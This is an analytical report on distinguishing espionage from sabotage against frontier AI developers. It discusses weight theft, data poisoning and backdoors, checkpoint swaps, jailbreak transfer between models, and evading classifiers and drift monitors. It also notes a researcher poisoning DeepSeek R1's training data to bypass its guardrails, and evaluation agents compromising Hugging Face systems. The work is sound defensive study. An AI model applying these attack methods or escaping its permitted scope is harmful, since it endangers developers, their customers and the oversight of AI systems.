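# Industrial Espionage and Strategic Sabotage in AI Competition: Why They Are Hard to Tell Apart

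## What AI developers hold and how an intruder reaches it

Industrial espionage against an AI developer means obtaining its secrets without permission, for commercial or technological advantage. Strategic sabotage means deliberately damaging, degrading or altering a rival's system to shift power between states. Both usually begin with unauthorised entry into a computer system, and a company that discovers an intruder often cannot tell which of the two it has interrupted. The intruder may be there to copy a model, to damage it or, for now, only to secure a way back in. How far the evidence can settle the question depends a good deal on what AI developers hold, where they store it and who has access to it.

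### From raw data to a product

The companies in this report build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. Most of these are large language models, which learn to produce text and computer code from enormous quantities of both. To build one, a developer first scrapes public websites and code repositories, buys collections from commercial aggregators, and filters the result. An intruder at this stage can copy the dataset, although much of it is already public, or the developer's private filters. An attacker can also place chosen examples in the training data to change what the model learns, which security researchers call data poisoning. This may not require an intrusion, because the developer collects data from the open web.

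The next stage is the training run, in which thousands of specialised chips work for weeks or months. The model predicts the next fragment of text, and the software measures how wrong the prediction was (the loss) and adjusts the model's internal numbers (the weights) so that later predictions are slightly better. Someone with read access can copy the code and settings that control this process, and someone with write access can change them. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) exclude bugs planted in training software from their scope but consider them quite plausible, especially in an arms race between the United States and China.

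Developers save snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout a training run. Each checkpoint is a complete model, though not fully trained, so a thief does not have to wait for the run to end. Banerjee and Aarne argue that crude tampering with a checkpoint is fairly easy to catch. Setting weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise makes the loss jump away from the curve the developer has logged. They worry more about a swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and puts it in place of the real one. As a defence, they favour a checksum, a short fingerprint computed from the file, which the developer signs and checks again at each later stage.

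The raw model then goes through further tuning, or post-training. People write example answers and rate the model's replies, and the developer trains on the results. Most of this data is private, so tampering with it generally requires inside access. But an intruder with that access can study the filters and write examples that will pass them. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet this data less strictly than web text, because they expect poisoned data from the internet more than from colleagues.

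Finally, the developer deploys the model to its own staff, to customers over an application programming interface (API), or on machines that another organisation runs. API customers send and receive text without seeing the weights, though they can imitate the model by distillation, which is training another model on its outputs. An intruder who gets behind the interface could copy the weights, read customers' queries or replace the model with a different one. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of goals that the company updated in October 2026, its engineers have a prototype that guards against such a replacement by checking whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, they put signatures on all internal traffic in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The signatures have so far caught one integrity glitch, which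 was benign.

### The assets

A model's weights are the obvious target. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND (2024), deals only with weights, on the ground that they condense all the data, computing and engineering that went into a model. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which a thief would avoid. To run a stolen model, the thief needs computing power, which RAND priced at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and knowledge of the architecture (how the model's parts are arranged), which the thief might infer from the weights themselves. The defender's one natural advantage is that a frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage, so a watchful company has some chance of noticing when they are copied out.

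The architecture is tiny by comparison, and an engineer can memorize it. The same is largely true of algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make training work or make it cheaper. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that these are scattered across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass one on. Source code contains some of these insights and is also used to build the next model, so it is valuable to both thieves and saboteurs.

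Chips and data centres are a different sort of asset because they cannot be copied over a network. An attacker can cut them off, damage them or tamper with equipment before it arrives. They matter more to developers' security plans as the companies build their own. In October 2026, Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to its goals, citing its growing construction programme.

The standard classification in information security divides harms to these assets into breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, and an intruder who steals model weights breaches it. Integrity means that data and systems remain authentic and uncorrupted. An attacker breaches it by giving a frontier model a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Availability means that the system works when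 people need it, and an attacker breaches it by flooding a data centre with traffic until it stops responding. Espionage attacks confidentiality, while sabotage attacks integrity or availability.

Confidentiality, integrity and availability get very unequal attention. Banerjee and Aarne judge that commercial pressure protects availability, because an outage costs money the same day, and that RAND's study has at least started the work on confidentiality. They find no equivalent for integrity, the property a patient saboteur would most want to break.

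### RAND's map of the ways in

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and combined their views with published evidence of real attacks. It identified 38 routes to a model's weights, in nine categories. Many are familiar computer security problems, such as unpatched software, guessed passwords and forgotten extra copies of sensitive files. Others involve people (bribery, extortion, getting one's own candidate hired) or physical access, including armed break-in and military takeover. A few, such as distillation, are specific to AI. Some of the cheap routes are surprisingly effective. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

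RAND sorts attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each level requires a system to hold off the corresponding class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it can probably stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who spray attacks at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
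| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial espionage groups, disgruntled employees | Copy-resistant software around the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights outside production use, eight layers |

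In 2024 RAND judged that no one could yet achieve SL5, and thought that some of the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and install. The upper rows of the table are less reliable than the lower ones, because the experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about state attackers. Some thought SL3 would be enough to keep everyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

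A larger limit for this report is that RAND's analysis covers only theft. It acknowledges integrity and availability but sets them aside, along with data poisoning. Many of the 38 routes would work just as well for sabotage, since a stolen password or a bribed engineer gets an attacker inside, whatever the aim. For example, RAND cites the hacking campaign known as Operation Aurora for the trade secrets it compromised at Google and other American companies, but it also cites a 2010 *Wired* article by Kim Zetter, which reported that the Google hackers had been able to alter source code.

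Defences against theft work less well against tampering. A hardware limit on outgoing data is a strong obstacle to an intruder who needs to remove terabytes, but it does nothing to stop one who wants to bring in a small change. A developer could probably rise a level or two on RAND's scale and remain about as exposed to tampering as before, unless it also adopted measures that help against both theft and tampering, such as fewer authorised people, thorough logs and regular comparison of systems against a known-good baseline.

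### What developers say about their own security

The leading American developers describe their security goals and measures but say much less about the level of security they have reached. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that it had implemented the security measures of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which it designed to protect model weights against non-state attackers. These include limits on outgoing bandwidth and systems that require two people to authorise an action. Its October 2026 roadmap keeps the goal of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but Anthropic adds that it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. By July 2027 it aims to greatly strengthen its defences against attempts to compromise both weights and training. In May 2026 the company doubted that the isolated networks RAND's top security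 level calls for were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some systems in isolation soon, though it had postponed the accompanying physical security.

Anthropic appears to want stronger security for the AI industry as a whole than it claims for itself. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's industry-wide recommendations name RAND's SL4, and finds it odd that Anthropic does not bind itself to the same standard.

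Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses RAND's numbered security levels as goals, not as a checklist. It recommends a minimum of level "2+" for models that could seriously help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, level 3 for models that have substantially sped up AI development, and level 4 for models that can fully automate the work of Google's AI research teams. Google concedes that a model of great use in cyberattacks might interest well-resourced states, but it recommends only 2+ for such a model because society can adapt and tighter security would slow innovation. By RAND's definitions, that level would not stop those states. Google says that its actual security may commonly exceed these minimums, but does not say by how much. The framework applies its levels to unauthorised modification as well as theft, and 2+ can include a review of training data for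 signs of tampering.

OpenAI hurriedly strengthened its security controls in the summer of 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists encrypted checkpoints, tighter access controls and stricter isolation during development, and *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some frontier training while engineers hardened the infrastructure. OpenAI made these changes because agents running a cyber evaluation had compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so it designed them at least partly to contain its own models. How well they would work against a foreign intelligence service is unknown.

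All of this is self-reported, and Anthropic openly redacts parts of its roadmap to avoid informing attackers. Outsiders occasionally learn more when something goes wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's API. For roughly two weeks, their access included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. They took no weights and did not breach the core networks, but the company learned of the access from an outside tip, after it had been open for several weeks.

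### Private companies with strategic assets

Private companies own frontier models because they paid for them, and they recover the money by selling access. They therefore have to keep the models online for customers, whereas a government that owned one might lock it in a sealed facility. RAND considered it infeasible to defend a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers.

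Governments have come to depend on AI. Banerjee and Aarne cite a rise in the potential value of the US Department of Defense's AI contracts from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023, and they expect AI to become central to weapons and their development. Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, with rapid effects on the global balance of power. A government that believes even part of this will start to see a rival's training run as a military matter.

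The main state rivals are the United States and China. The leading American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and the leading Chinese ones include DeepSeek and Alibaba. Firms within each country also compete with one another. Both governments have large forces for cyber operations. RAND cites a 2023 statement by the FBI director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. It also cites press reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011.

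More cases of theft and leakage are publicly known than cases of sabotage. They include Operation Aurora, and RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Those models came from Meta and the French company Mistral, and neither leak was a known state operation. As of October 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a state damaging a rival's frontier model. The closest example Banerjee and Aarne give is of a lone security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who planted text in public code repositories on which DeepSeek trained its R1 model, so that users could get past the model's safety guardrails. States have sabotaged other technology, as in the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme, but Banerjee and Aarne think state sabotage of AI is unlikely at current capability levels, because they see no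 urgent race yet and AI is not yet essential to making weapons.

Their explanation may well be right, though the lack of public reports is weak evidence for it. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most advanced intruders stay inside for years before anyone finds them. Theft can also come to light in more ways than sabotage. Stolen weights can appear on the internet or in a competitor's product, while a model that someone has made slightly worse may look like one that trained badly.

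## Espionage, sabotage and preparation for sabotage

An intruder who copies an AI developer's checkpoint has committed espionage, and one who corrupts it has committed sabotage. An intruder might also leave everything alone and only set up a way to get back in. Security officials call this pre-positioning if the plan is to do damage later. It is the hardest of these acts to classify, because when the developer finds the intruder, nothing is missing or broken, and the label depends on what the intruder meant to do next.

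### How the US military defines them

The US military has had to define these acts carefully because commanders need to know what their orders allow. Its manual on the subject is Joint Publication 3-12. The current edition, listed among the references in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), dates from December 2022. It is unclassified, but only holders of a Department of Defense (DOD) access card can read it, according to DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines ‘expeditionary cyberspace operations’* (2023). The last public edition is DOD's *JP 3-12* of June 2018. At least some of the 2018 wording seems to have survived. *Distinguishing Electromagnetic Attack from Offensive Cyberspace Actions* (Olson, Catudal and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, lists the 2022 edition as its source and gives a definition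 of attack that matches the older one word for word. The 2018 text on exploitation may have changed since.

DOD's forces take two kinds of action inside foreign networks, exploitation and attack. An attack creates "noticeable denial effects", meaning the network's owner loses the use of something. It can degrade a system by cutting it to some percentage of its capacity, disrupt it by stopping it completely for a time, or destroy it by stopping it beyond repair. An attacker can also manipulate information so that the network appears to work normally while something fails in the physical world. Exploitation is everything else these forces do in hostile or neutral networks.

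Exploitation in DOD's sense is therefore much broader than spying. It includes collecting information, gaining and keeping access, moving to a better position inside the network, and placing tools there for later use. Copying an enemy's files and installing the means to wipe them next year both count as exploitation. DOD thus separates sabotage fairly sharply from the activities that precede it, but does not distinguish espionage from preparation for sabotage.

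The definition of attack also fits AI models rather poorly, because DOD wrote it with networks and machinery in mind. A sabotaged model could answer every query on time and at full capacity, but slightly worse. DOD expects users to notice an attack "either immediately or eventually", but a developer might never realise that its model should have been better. The definition fits backdoors even less well. A backdoor that makes the model write insecure code for certain customers denies nobody the use of anything, so on a literal reading the person who planted it was only exploiting the network. The broader definition of sabotage, which includes altering a system as well as damaging it, avoids this problem.

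DOD uses a separate criterion to classify missions as offensive operations, defensive operations or the running of its own networks. The classification is "based only on the intent or objective of the issuing authority". Exploitation and attack can each be part of an offensive mission or of a defensive one that reaches into foreign networks, so an outsider who watched every keystroke might still not know which kind of mission it was.

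DOD can accept this because it knows its own orders, but it does not claim to know anyone else's. It tells its planners to describe an adversary's actions as "malicious cyberspace activity", because the adversary's objectives may be uncertain, and to use more specific words such as sabotage only according to the effects. The Air Force's own definition of malicious activity, which Olson and colleagues reproduce, covers any unauthorised attempt to compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability, so it includes both stealing a model and destroying one.

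### One intrusion, step by step

An intruder first has to get into an AI developer's network, perhaps with an engineer's stolen password or through unpatched software. The password may soon change, so the intruder next sets up another way in that will still work, a step called persistence. The engineer's account probably does not reach the most valuable systems, so the intruder then looks for higher privileges, such as those of an administrator who manages storage or schedules training runs.

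The intruder uses those privileges to learn where the company keeps its checkpoints, who uses them and when, and which alarms would go off if someone moved a large file. This is slow work. The US Army War College's *Strategic Cyberspace Operations Guide* says that cyber operations are quick to carry out but often take so much preparation that a unit working on one adversary's networks may have to start over to switch to another target. The 2022 edition of the military's manual, as quoted by DefenseScoop, similarly warns that developing access "can often take significant time".

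The intruder does not have to commit to espionage or sabotage until then. The same person, using the same account, can copy the checkpoint, corrupt it, or log out and wait.

Copying requires read access, and corrupting requires write access. If a developer strictly separated the two, a thief and a saboteur would need different permissions, and their steps might differ earlier. In ordinary networks, though, administrators commonly have both kinds of access, and so does an intruder who becomes an administrator. The rule that the acts share every step but the last describes well how companies usually run their systems, but they could make it less true by separating these permissions.

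Sabotage also tends to involve espionage, because a saboteur has to learn how the target works and does so by copying documents, settings and code. A thief doesn't need to break anything, so a company that finds evidence of copying knows that espionage took place but not whether it was preparation for sabotage.

All this preparation happens inside the victim's network. In a 2017 interview for Defense One's *Writing the Rules of Cyberwar*, the cybersecurity scholar Ben Buchanan contrasted this with the Cold War, when a country could do most of the work of preparing a missile on its own territory. A country that wants to be able to attack a network has to enter it beforehand and stay there, because it can lose access whenever the owner reconfigures the system. A government that only wants the option of sabotage therefore has a reason to break in long before it decides to carry it out.

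### What the act is and what it is for

The phrases "industrial espionage" and "strategic sabotage" differ in both the act (copying or damaging) and the motive (commercial gain or national power). Either act can have either motive, as these invented examples show.

| | For commercial gain | For national power |
|---|---|---|
| **Copying** | A start-up bribes a rival's engineer for training code, so that it can release a competing product sooner | An intelligence service copies a frontier model's weights for its armed forces to run |
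| **Damaging** | A company corrupts a competitor's training run to delay a product launch | A government degrades another state's model because it expects that state to design weapons with it |

The columns are harder to keep apart than the rows. Suppose that government hackers steal a model's weights and pass them to a company at home, which sells a chatbot to the public and a planning tool to the army. The theft served both commercial and military purposes, though the hackers may have cared about only one of them. Private companies own the strategic assets in AI, so this overlap is likely to be common.

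The person who steals may not know the reason for the theft. DOD notes that states sometimes hand operations to front companies, patriotic hackers or criminals, and that more sophisticated groups can co-opt small ones, often without their knowledge. It also counts traditional allies among the states that might spy on the United States. A bribed engineer might believe that a competitor was paying when the money came from an intelligence service, so even a full and honest confession would name the wrong sponsor.

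Misjudging what an attacker did usually harms a victim's recovery more than misjudging why. A developer that blames a foreign government for a competitor's theft has lost the same weights whoever took them, but one that mistakes tampering for theft may keep using a model it should not trust. The motive matters more to governments, which must decide whether a foreign state is involved and how to respond.

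### Cases that strain the definitions

Stuxnet, a malicious program reportedly built by the United States and Israel, is the best-known case of sabotage by computer. It reached the equipment that controlled uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran and made the centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while their operators saw normal readings, which is almost exactly what DOD means by manipulation. The sabotage is this clear only in hindsight. According to Buchanan, the attackers first spent months if not years on reconnaissance inside Iranian networks. Had the Iranians caught them then, they would have found people who were only collecting information about how a facility worked.

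In 2011 researchers at a university laboratory in Budapest found Duqu, a program that shared a good deal of code with Stuxnet. Duqu recorded keystrokes, gathered information about the systems it was on, and by default deleted itself after about a month. It had no component for interfering with industrial equipment, so judged by what it did, it was an espionage tool. The security company Symantec nevertheless called it the precursor to the next Stuxnet, because it thought the operators were collecting design documents to help them attack an industrial site later. Symantec may be right, but a team that builds both spying tools and weapons would naturally reuse its code, so the resemblance is better evidence of who wrote Duqu than of why. There seems to be no public evidence of a later attack that used what Duqu collected.

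American agencies have described one Chinese hacking campaign as preparation for sabotage and another as espionage. In February 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and the FBI said that the group known as Volt Typhoon was pre-positioning to disrupt American infrastructure in a crisis or conflict. The group had got into communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. China has denied involvement. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA described a campaign against several telecommunications companies, known as Salt Typhoon, as cyber espionage. Those hackers took customers' call records and the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics.

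Both judgments seem reasonable, but the hackers' capabilities do not explain most of the difference between them. An intruder with deep access to a telephone company's equipment could probably interrupt calls as well as listen to them, and an intruder in a water company could copy its files. In the case of Volt Typhoon, the agencies based their judgment partly on the choice of targets, which they thought did not fit ordinary spying. A water company has few secrets that a foreign intelligence service would want, whereas a telephone company has many. The choice of target would not reveal an intruder's purpose at a frontier AI developer, because its training cluster is an excellent target for theft and an equally good one for sabotage.

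Conversely, an act of espionage may have had the effect of sabotage in 2012, when much of Syria lost its internet connection. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, has said that the outage was not a deliberate attack. In his account, as Buchanan tells Defense One, someone trying to spy took down the connection by mistake. Nobody has publicly confirmed this, and Buchanan himself thinks it is hard to know whether the particulars are true.

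The *Strategic Cyberspace Operations Guide* lists unintended cascading effects among the basic features of cyberspace, because laboratory testing can never fully establish how a tool will behave elsewhere or where it might spread. Such accidents could presumably happen at an AI developer too. For example, a clumsy thief who copied terabytes from a busy storage system might crash a training run without meaning to.

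### Three tests for the line

One could distinguish espionage from sabotage by the effect of an intrusion, the intention behind it or the capability the intruder leaves behind. The following classification of the cases relies on published accounts.

| Case | Effect | Intention | Capability left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, during reconnaissance | Espionage | Preparation for sabotage | Depends how far the intruders had got |
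| Stuxnet, once active | Sabotage | Sabotage | Sabotage |
| Duqu | Espionage | Disputed | Little, if it deleted itself |
| Volt Typhoon | No reported damage | Pre-positioning, according to US agencies | Pre-positioning |
| Salt Typhoon | Espionage | Espionage, according to US agencies | Probably enough to disrupt service |
| Syrian outage | Sabotage | Espionage, if Snowden is right | Unknown |

DOD classifies actions by their effects, which investigators can look for in the victim's own systems without guessing at anyone's intentions. But this test can't identify sabotage until the damage is done. It would classify Volt Typhoon as espionage, though the campaign collects unusually little intelligence, until it disrupted something like a water supply. The test would also count accidental damage, such as the breaking of the Syrian internet, as sabotage, and it doesn't help with damage that nobody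 notices.

Intention gives a better answer for Syria, and it is the only one of the tests that can define pre-positioning. But victims cannot see intentions, and they have sometimes guessed them badly. In the 1990s, in a case known as Moonlight Maze, Russian hackers got into a wide range of American networks, none of them classified. Richard Clarke, then a senior national security official, called it pre-war reconnaissance, and John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, told Congress that the country was in the middle of a cyber war. According to Buchanan, it was just intelligence collection. In Solar Sunrise, another case from that decade, American officials worried that Iraq was trying to delay military deployments, but investigators traced the intrusions to three teenagers.

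Sometimes even knowing an intruder's intentions would not be enough to classify an intrusion. Nitro Zeus was a reported American plan for a cyberattack on Iran if nuclear negotiations failed. It apparently involved a fair amount of preparation inside Iranian networks, but the United States never carried it out. Its planners were presumably both preparing for sabotage and insuring themselves against a diplomatic failure. The intention may also be defensive. In the 2000s the United States broke into the systems of Chinese hackers to learn how they operated and protect itself better, but Buchanan doubts that China would have seen this as defensive. He calls this problem, in which one side's defensive intrusion looks like a threat to the other, the cybersecurity dilemma.

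Intentions can also change after the intrusion. In 2017 anonymous officials told the *Washington Post* about an American operation to place code in sensitive Russian systems for Russia to find and take as a warning. Alyza Sebenius, who interviewed Buchanan for Defense One, pointed out that nothing would stop an American leader from using the same code to attack. A government that discovers such an implant has to consider what anyone who might later control it could do with it.

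Under the capability test, investigators set intentions aside and ask what the intruder could do with the access and tools still in the network. For a defender this is probably the most useful question, because investigators can answer it at least partly from evidence and before anything breaks. But it counts far too many spies as potential saboteurs. Almost anyone with administrator rights can delete files, so a thief with enough access to copy a frontier model's weights will often meet the test. A tool with no use except destruction would be much stronger evidence, but its absence would prove little, since an intruder with ordinary remote access can bring one in later.

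Finding no capability for sabotage can also be misleading. An intruder who copies the design of a training system and erases every trace leaves no capability behind, but may still have taken most of what an attack would require. If Symantec was right about Duqu, its operators did something like this.

In practice people mix the tests, and the ordinary definitions require more than one. Whether an act was espionage or sabotage depends mostly on what happened, but sabotage must also be deliberate, which excludes accidents like the one Snowden described. Whether it was pre-positioning depends on intention. Capability is usually the best evidence of intention, though not very good evidence. Courts and treaties use different criteria.

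### Most intrusions stop at copying

The distinction is still useful. Most intrusions that come to light seem to end with someone copying information, and the known AI cases are also mostly theft and leakage, so a victim who assumes espionage will usually be right. Suppose, for illustration, that 98 of every 100 intrusions never go beyond collection. A security team that guessed espionage every time, without looking at any evidence, would be wrong about only two of them. Moonlight Maze fits this pattern, since the officials who talked of war were mistaken and the intrusions were espionage.

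This is a sensible starting assumption, but there are reasons not to rely on it too heavily. Nobody knows the true proportion, partly because sabotage of a model is easier to miss than theft. Some intrusions stop at collection only because the victim throws the intruder out. Others stop there because the crisis that would have triggered the attack never comes, and statistics would count Nitro Zeus as collection only for this reason. An average over all targets is also a poor guide to a rival state's most important training run, because that is where a saboteur would make an exception.

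Remaining doubt about whether an intruder meant to steal or to sabotage matters more for some decisions than for others. It hardly affects the immediate response. When a journalist asked Ash Carter, President Obama's secretary of defense, what Russian hackers had been after in the Pentagon's networks, he essentially said that he did not know, but that the priority was to get them out as fast as possible. An AI developer can also remove an intruder before settling that question. Afterwards, it has to choose whether to keep using the checkpoints that the intruder could have changed. If it puts the chance of tampering at two per cent, it might reasonably keep using them for a customer-service chatbot, but throw away a month of training on a model that it intends to sell to an army.

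## How stolen knowledge of a model helps an attack on it

A developer that can prove nobody altered its checkpoints still has a problem if the intruder copied one. Whoever holds the copy can study it for weaknesses and later use them against the original. The theft would then have helped prepare an attack, even if the thief had no such plan at the time.

### White boxes and black boxes

Security researchers distinguish attackers by how much they know about a model. Wyatt Hoffman (2021) uses the standard terms in *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. An attacker with white-box knowledge knows everything about the model, including its weights, architecture, training data and training methods. An attacker with black-box knowledge knows little or nothing about how the model works inside and has to learn from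 how it responds to inputs. Many real attackers fall in between. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's knowledge.

An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which small changes to a file, a picture or a prompt would push the model towards a mistake. The calculation is much the same as the one developers use in training, but applied to the input. A black-box attacker has to try a change, look at the result and try again.

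A copy also lets the attacker practise in private. Hoffman cites an estimate by Sven Krasser, chief scientist of the security company CrowdStrike, that an attacker with 500 tries has a better than 99 per cent chance of getting at least one malicious file past a detector that catches 99 per cent of them (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.993, if the tries are independent). Against a live system, about 495 of those tries would fail, and a competent defender would probably notice. With a stolen copy, the attacker can fail as often as necessary on a private computer, and the owner sees only the final attempt.

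An attack may have to get past more than the model itself, though. Developers often surround a model with other checks, and a thief who took only the weights cannot test an attack against those checks. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) describes experiments that paired a malware classifier with a second program that flags files unlike those in the training data. Attackers then had to choose their changes more carefully, because a change that made the classifier treat a file as harmless could also cause the second program to flag it.

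### Hoffman's case for breaking in early

Hoffman writes about machine-learning systems that defend computer networks, not frontier models. He presents his argument as a possible worst case and assumes that these defences will become good enough for states to rely on.

Hoffman explains that a malware detector learns assumptions about what malware looks like, and a file that violates them can fool it. The developer has to retrain the model to fix the flaw, rather than patch it as in ordinary software, and retraining may close one weakness and open another. Hoffman cites researchers who defeated 13 proposed defences and found they had to tune each attack to the specific defence. A serious attacker therefore needs to know the system it is targeting. A government's best defences are unlikely to be for sale, and probing them from outside may alert the defender. Hoffman concludes that the best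 way to learn about such a system may be to enter the network where engineers are training it and copy the data or the model, well before any planned attack. Once there, the intruder could also tamper with the training.

Hoffman's main example of how knowledge of a model can help an attacker is the security firm Skylight Cyber's 2019 examination of an antivirus product made by Cylance. Skylight reasoned, as quoted in the AI Incident Database, that anyone who truly understood how a model reached its decisions might be able to fool it consistently. Its researchers found that the product had a strong bias in favour of a certain video game. Hoffman reports that when they added text from the game's files to 384 malicious files, the product classed 84 per cent of them as benign. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning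 about the flaw, gives about 85 per cent but adds that Cylance's own tests found 50 per cent.

Cylance released a fix three days after learning of the problem, which seems to count against Hoffman's claim about patching. But the CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still use the features remaining in the model for similar tricks, and it did not expect an easy solution.

The Cylance case is good evidence that understanding a model helps an attacker, but it does little to show that the attacker has to break in to gain that understanding. Skylight worked from publicly accessible information about a commercial product. Hoffman acknowledges this, and his argument for intrusion depends on the assumption that states will face targets they cannot buy and take apart.

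He also describes an experiment in which researchers tampered with one per cent of a malware classifier's training data. They taught it to treat any file with a particular set of features as benign, and malicious files with those features then got through 97 per cent of the time. This is a backdoor, and creating one takes write access, or a way to slip samples into a collection that the developer uses. A copy of the data would presumably help in choosing features that no reviewer would find odd. (Experimenters have since poisoned language models as well.)

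Hoffman considers two ways he might be wrong. If machine-learning systems remain easy to fool, attackers can wait until they are in use and have no more reason to break in early than they do now. If the systems become robust, attackers have more reason to reach them during development. His argument is therefore strongest for models that are both hidden and hard to fool. Public chatbots are neither, since anyone can open an account and people regularly get past their safeguards. A model that a developer reserves for its own research, or adapts for an intelligence agency, fits the argument much better.

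### Practising on a different model

An attacker who cannot steal the target model may be able to practise on a substitute, such as an open-weight model that anyone can download. If an attack developed on the substitute also works on the target, researchers say it transfers. The more reliably attacks transfer, the less stealing the target helps an attacker.

Some attacks developed on one model work well enough on others to be worrying. Many of the experiments involve jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) took prompts that had defeated open models and tested them on closed ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Many worked, and those found on open models that were harder to fool tended to work better. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) prepared attacks on a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family and used them against one about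 sixteen times larger, with a fraction of the computation needed to attack the larger model directly.

Attacks that use altered images are less dependable. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) compares methods for altering an image so that a model misreads it. M-Attack-v2, an earlier method, succeeded between 5.5 and 39.5 per cent of the time, depending on which of six closed models was the target.

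How well an attack transfers between two models seems to depend largely on how alike they are. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 adversarial prompts through 20 open-weight models and compared all 380 ordered pairs. They measured similarity by checking whether two models treated the same harmless prompts as close to one another. No highly similar pair had weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs also shared weaknesses. The researchers then trained substitutes on the targets' answers to harmless questions, and attacks developed on those substitutes transferred better than they had before the training. If a model has a public API, an attacker could therefore get some of the benefit of stealing it by training a substitute on its answers instead.

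An exact copy of a model helps an attacker more than a good imitation does. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explain why with a simple mathematical model in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. A network turns an input x into a list of internal numbers φ(x), called a representation, and combines them using weights w to give the output w·φ(x). A second network can give the same output for every input even if its representation is a rotated version of the first's. Any change to the input then changes both outputs equally. But a change δ to the internal numbers shifts the first network's output by w·δ and the second's by a generally different amount, w·(Qδ), where Q is the rotation that turns the second network's representation into the first's.

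If the rotation is random and the attacker has chosen the best δ for the first network, the average size of the effect on the second is about √(2/(πH)) of the original, where H is the number of internal dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, that is a little over one per cent. The effect is also as likely to help the target as to harm it. For an attacker who has stolen an exact copy, there is no rotation, so the whole effect carries over.

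Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments. They trained ten image classifiers of the same design from different random starting points, then tried attacks made for one classifier on the others. Attacks on the input images worked about as well or slightly worse, while attacks on the internal numbers mostly failed.

An outsider can't normally edit a running model's internal representations directly, but the researchers argue that a picture has much the same effect in many models that accept both text and pictures. They managed to transfer image jailbreaks between such models only when the representations were very similar. A thief could probably use an exact copy to develop image attacks that would have failed if developed on a substitute.

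A stolen copy can also go out of date. *Snare* (2026) compared models with versions adapted using a small set of additional weights. Adversarial suffixes, which are strings added to a prompt and optimised against one model, almost never worked when moved between the original and the adapted version, in either direction. This result may still be compatible with Angell and colleagues' finding that similar models share weaknesses. Their main test used 33 known jailbreaking strategies, and a strategy may well survive a change that makes a finely tuned string fail. An owner who retrains a model after it is stolen might therefore defeat some of the thief's attacks but not others.

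Research on malware offers some support for this. *REPLICANT* (2026) trained software to disguise malicious files from a substitute detector. Of the finished files, 44.7 per cent got past a detector with a different architecture. When the software used its learned strategy to adapt each file to the new detector, it succeeded 87.4 per cent of the time within twenty attempts. An attacker may therefore learn something from a stolen model that remains useful after the owner has changed it, but the attacker must make those further attempts on the live system, where the owner may see them.

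### Filters, schedules and tests

Other stolen files can help a saboteur as much as the weights do. With a copy of the data filters, an attacker can test thousands of poisoned examples in private before planting any. Training plans show which of a company's runs will lead to its next flagship model, so a saboteur does not waste effort on an experiment the company is about to abandon. They may also show which base model the company's engineers will adapt for other products. Hoffman points out that a backdoor in such a model can pass into the models derived from it.

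The owner can make some of this knowledge less useful, but the remedies differ.

| What the intruder copied | What it could tell a saboteur | What the owner could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
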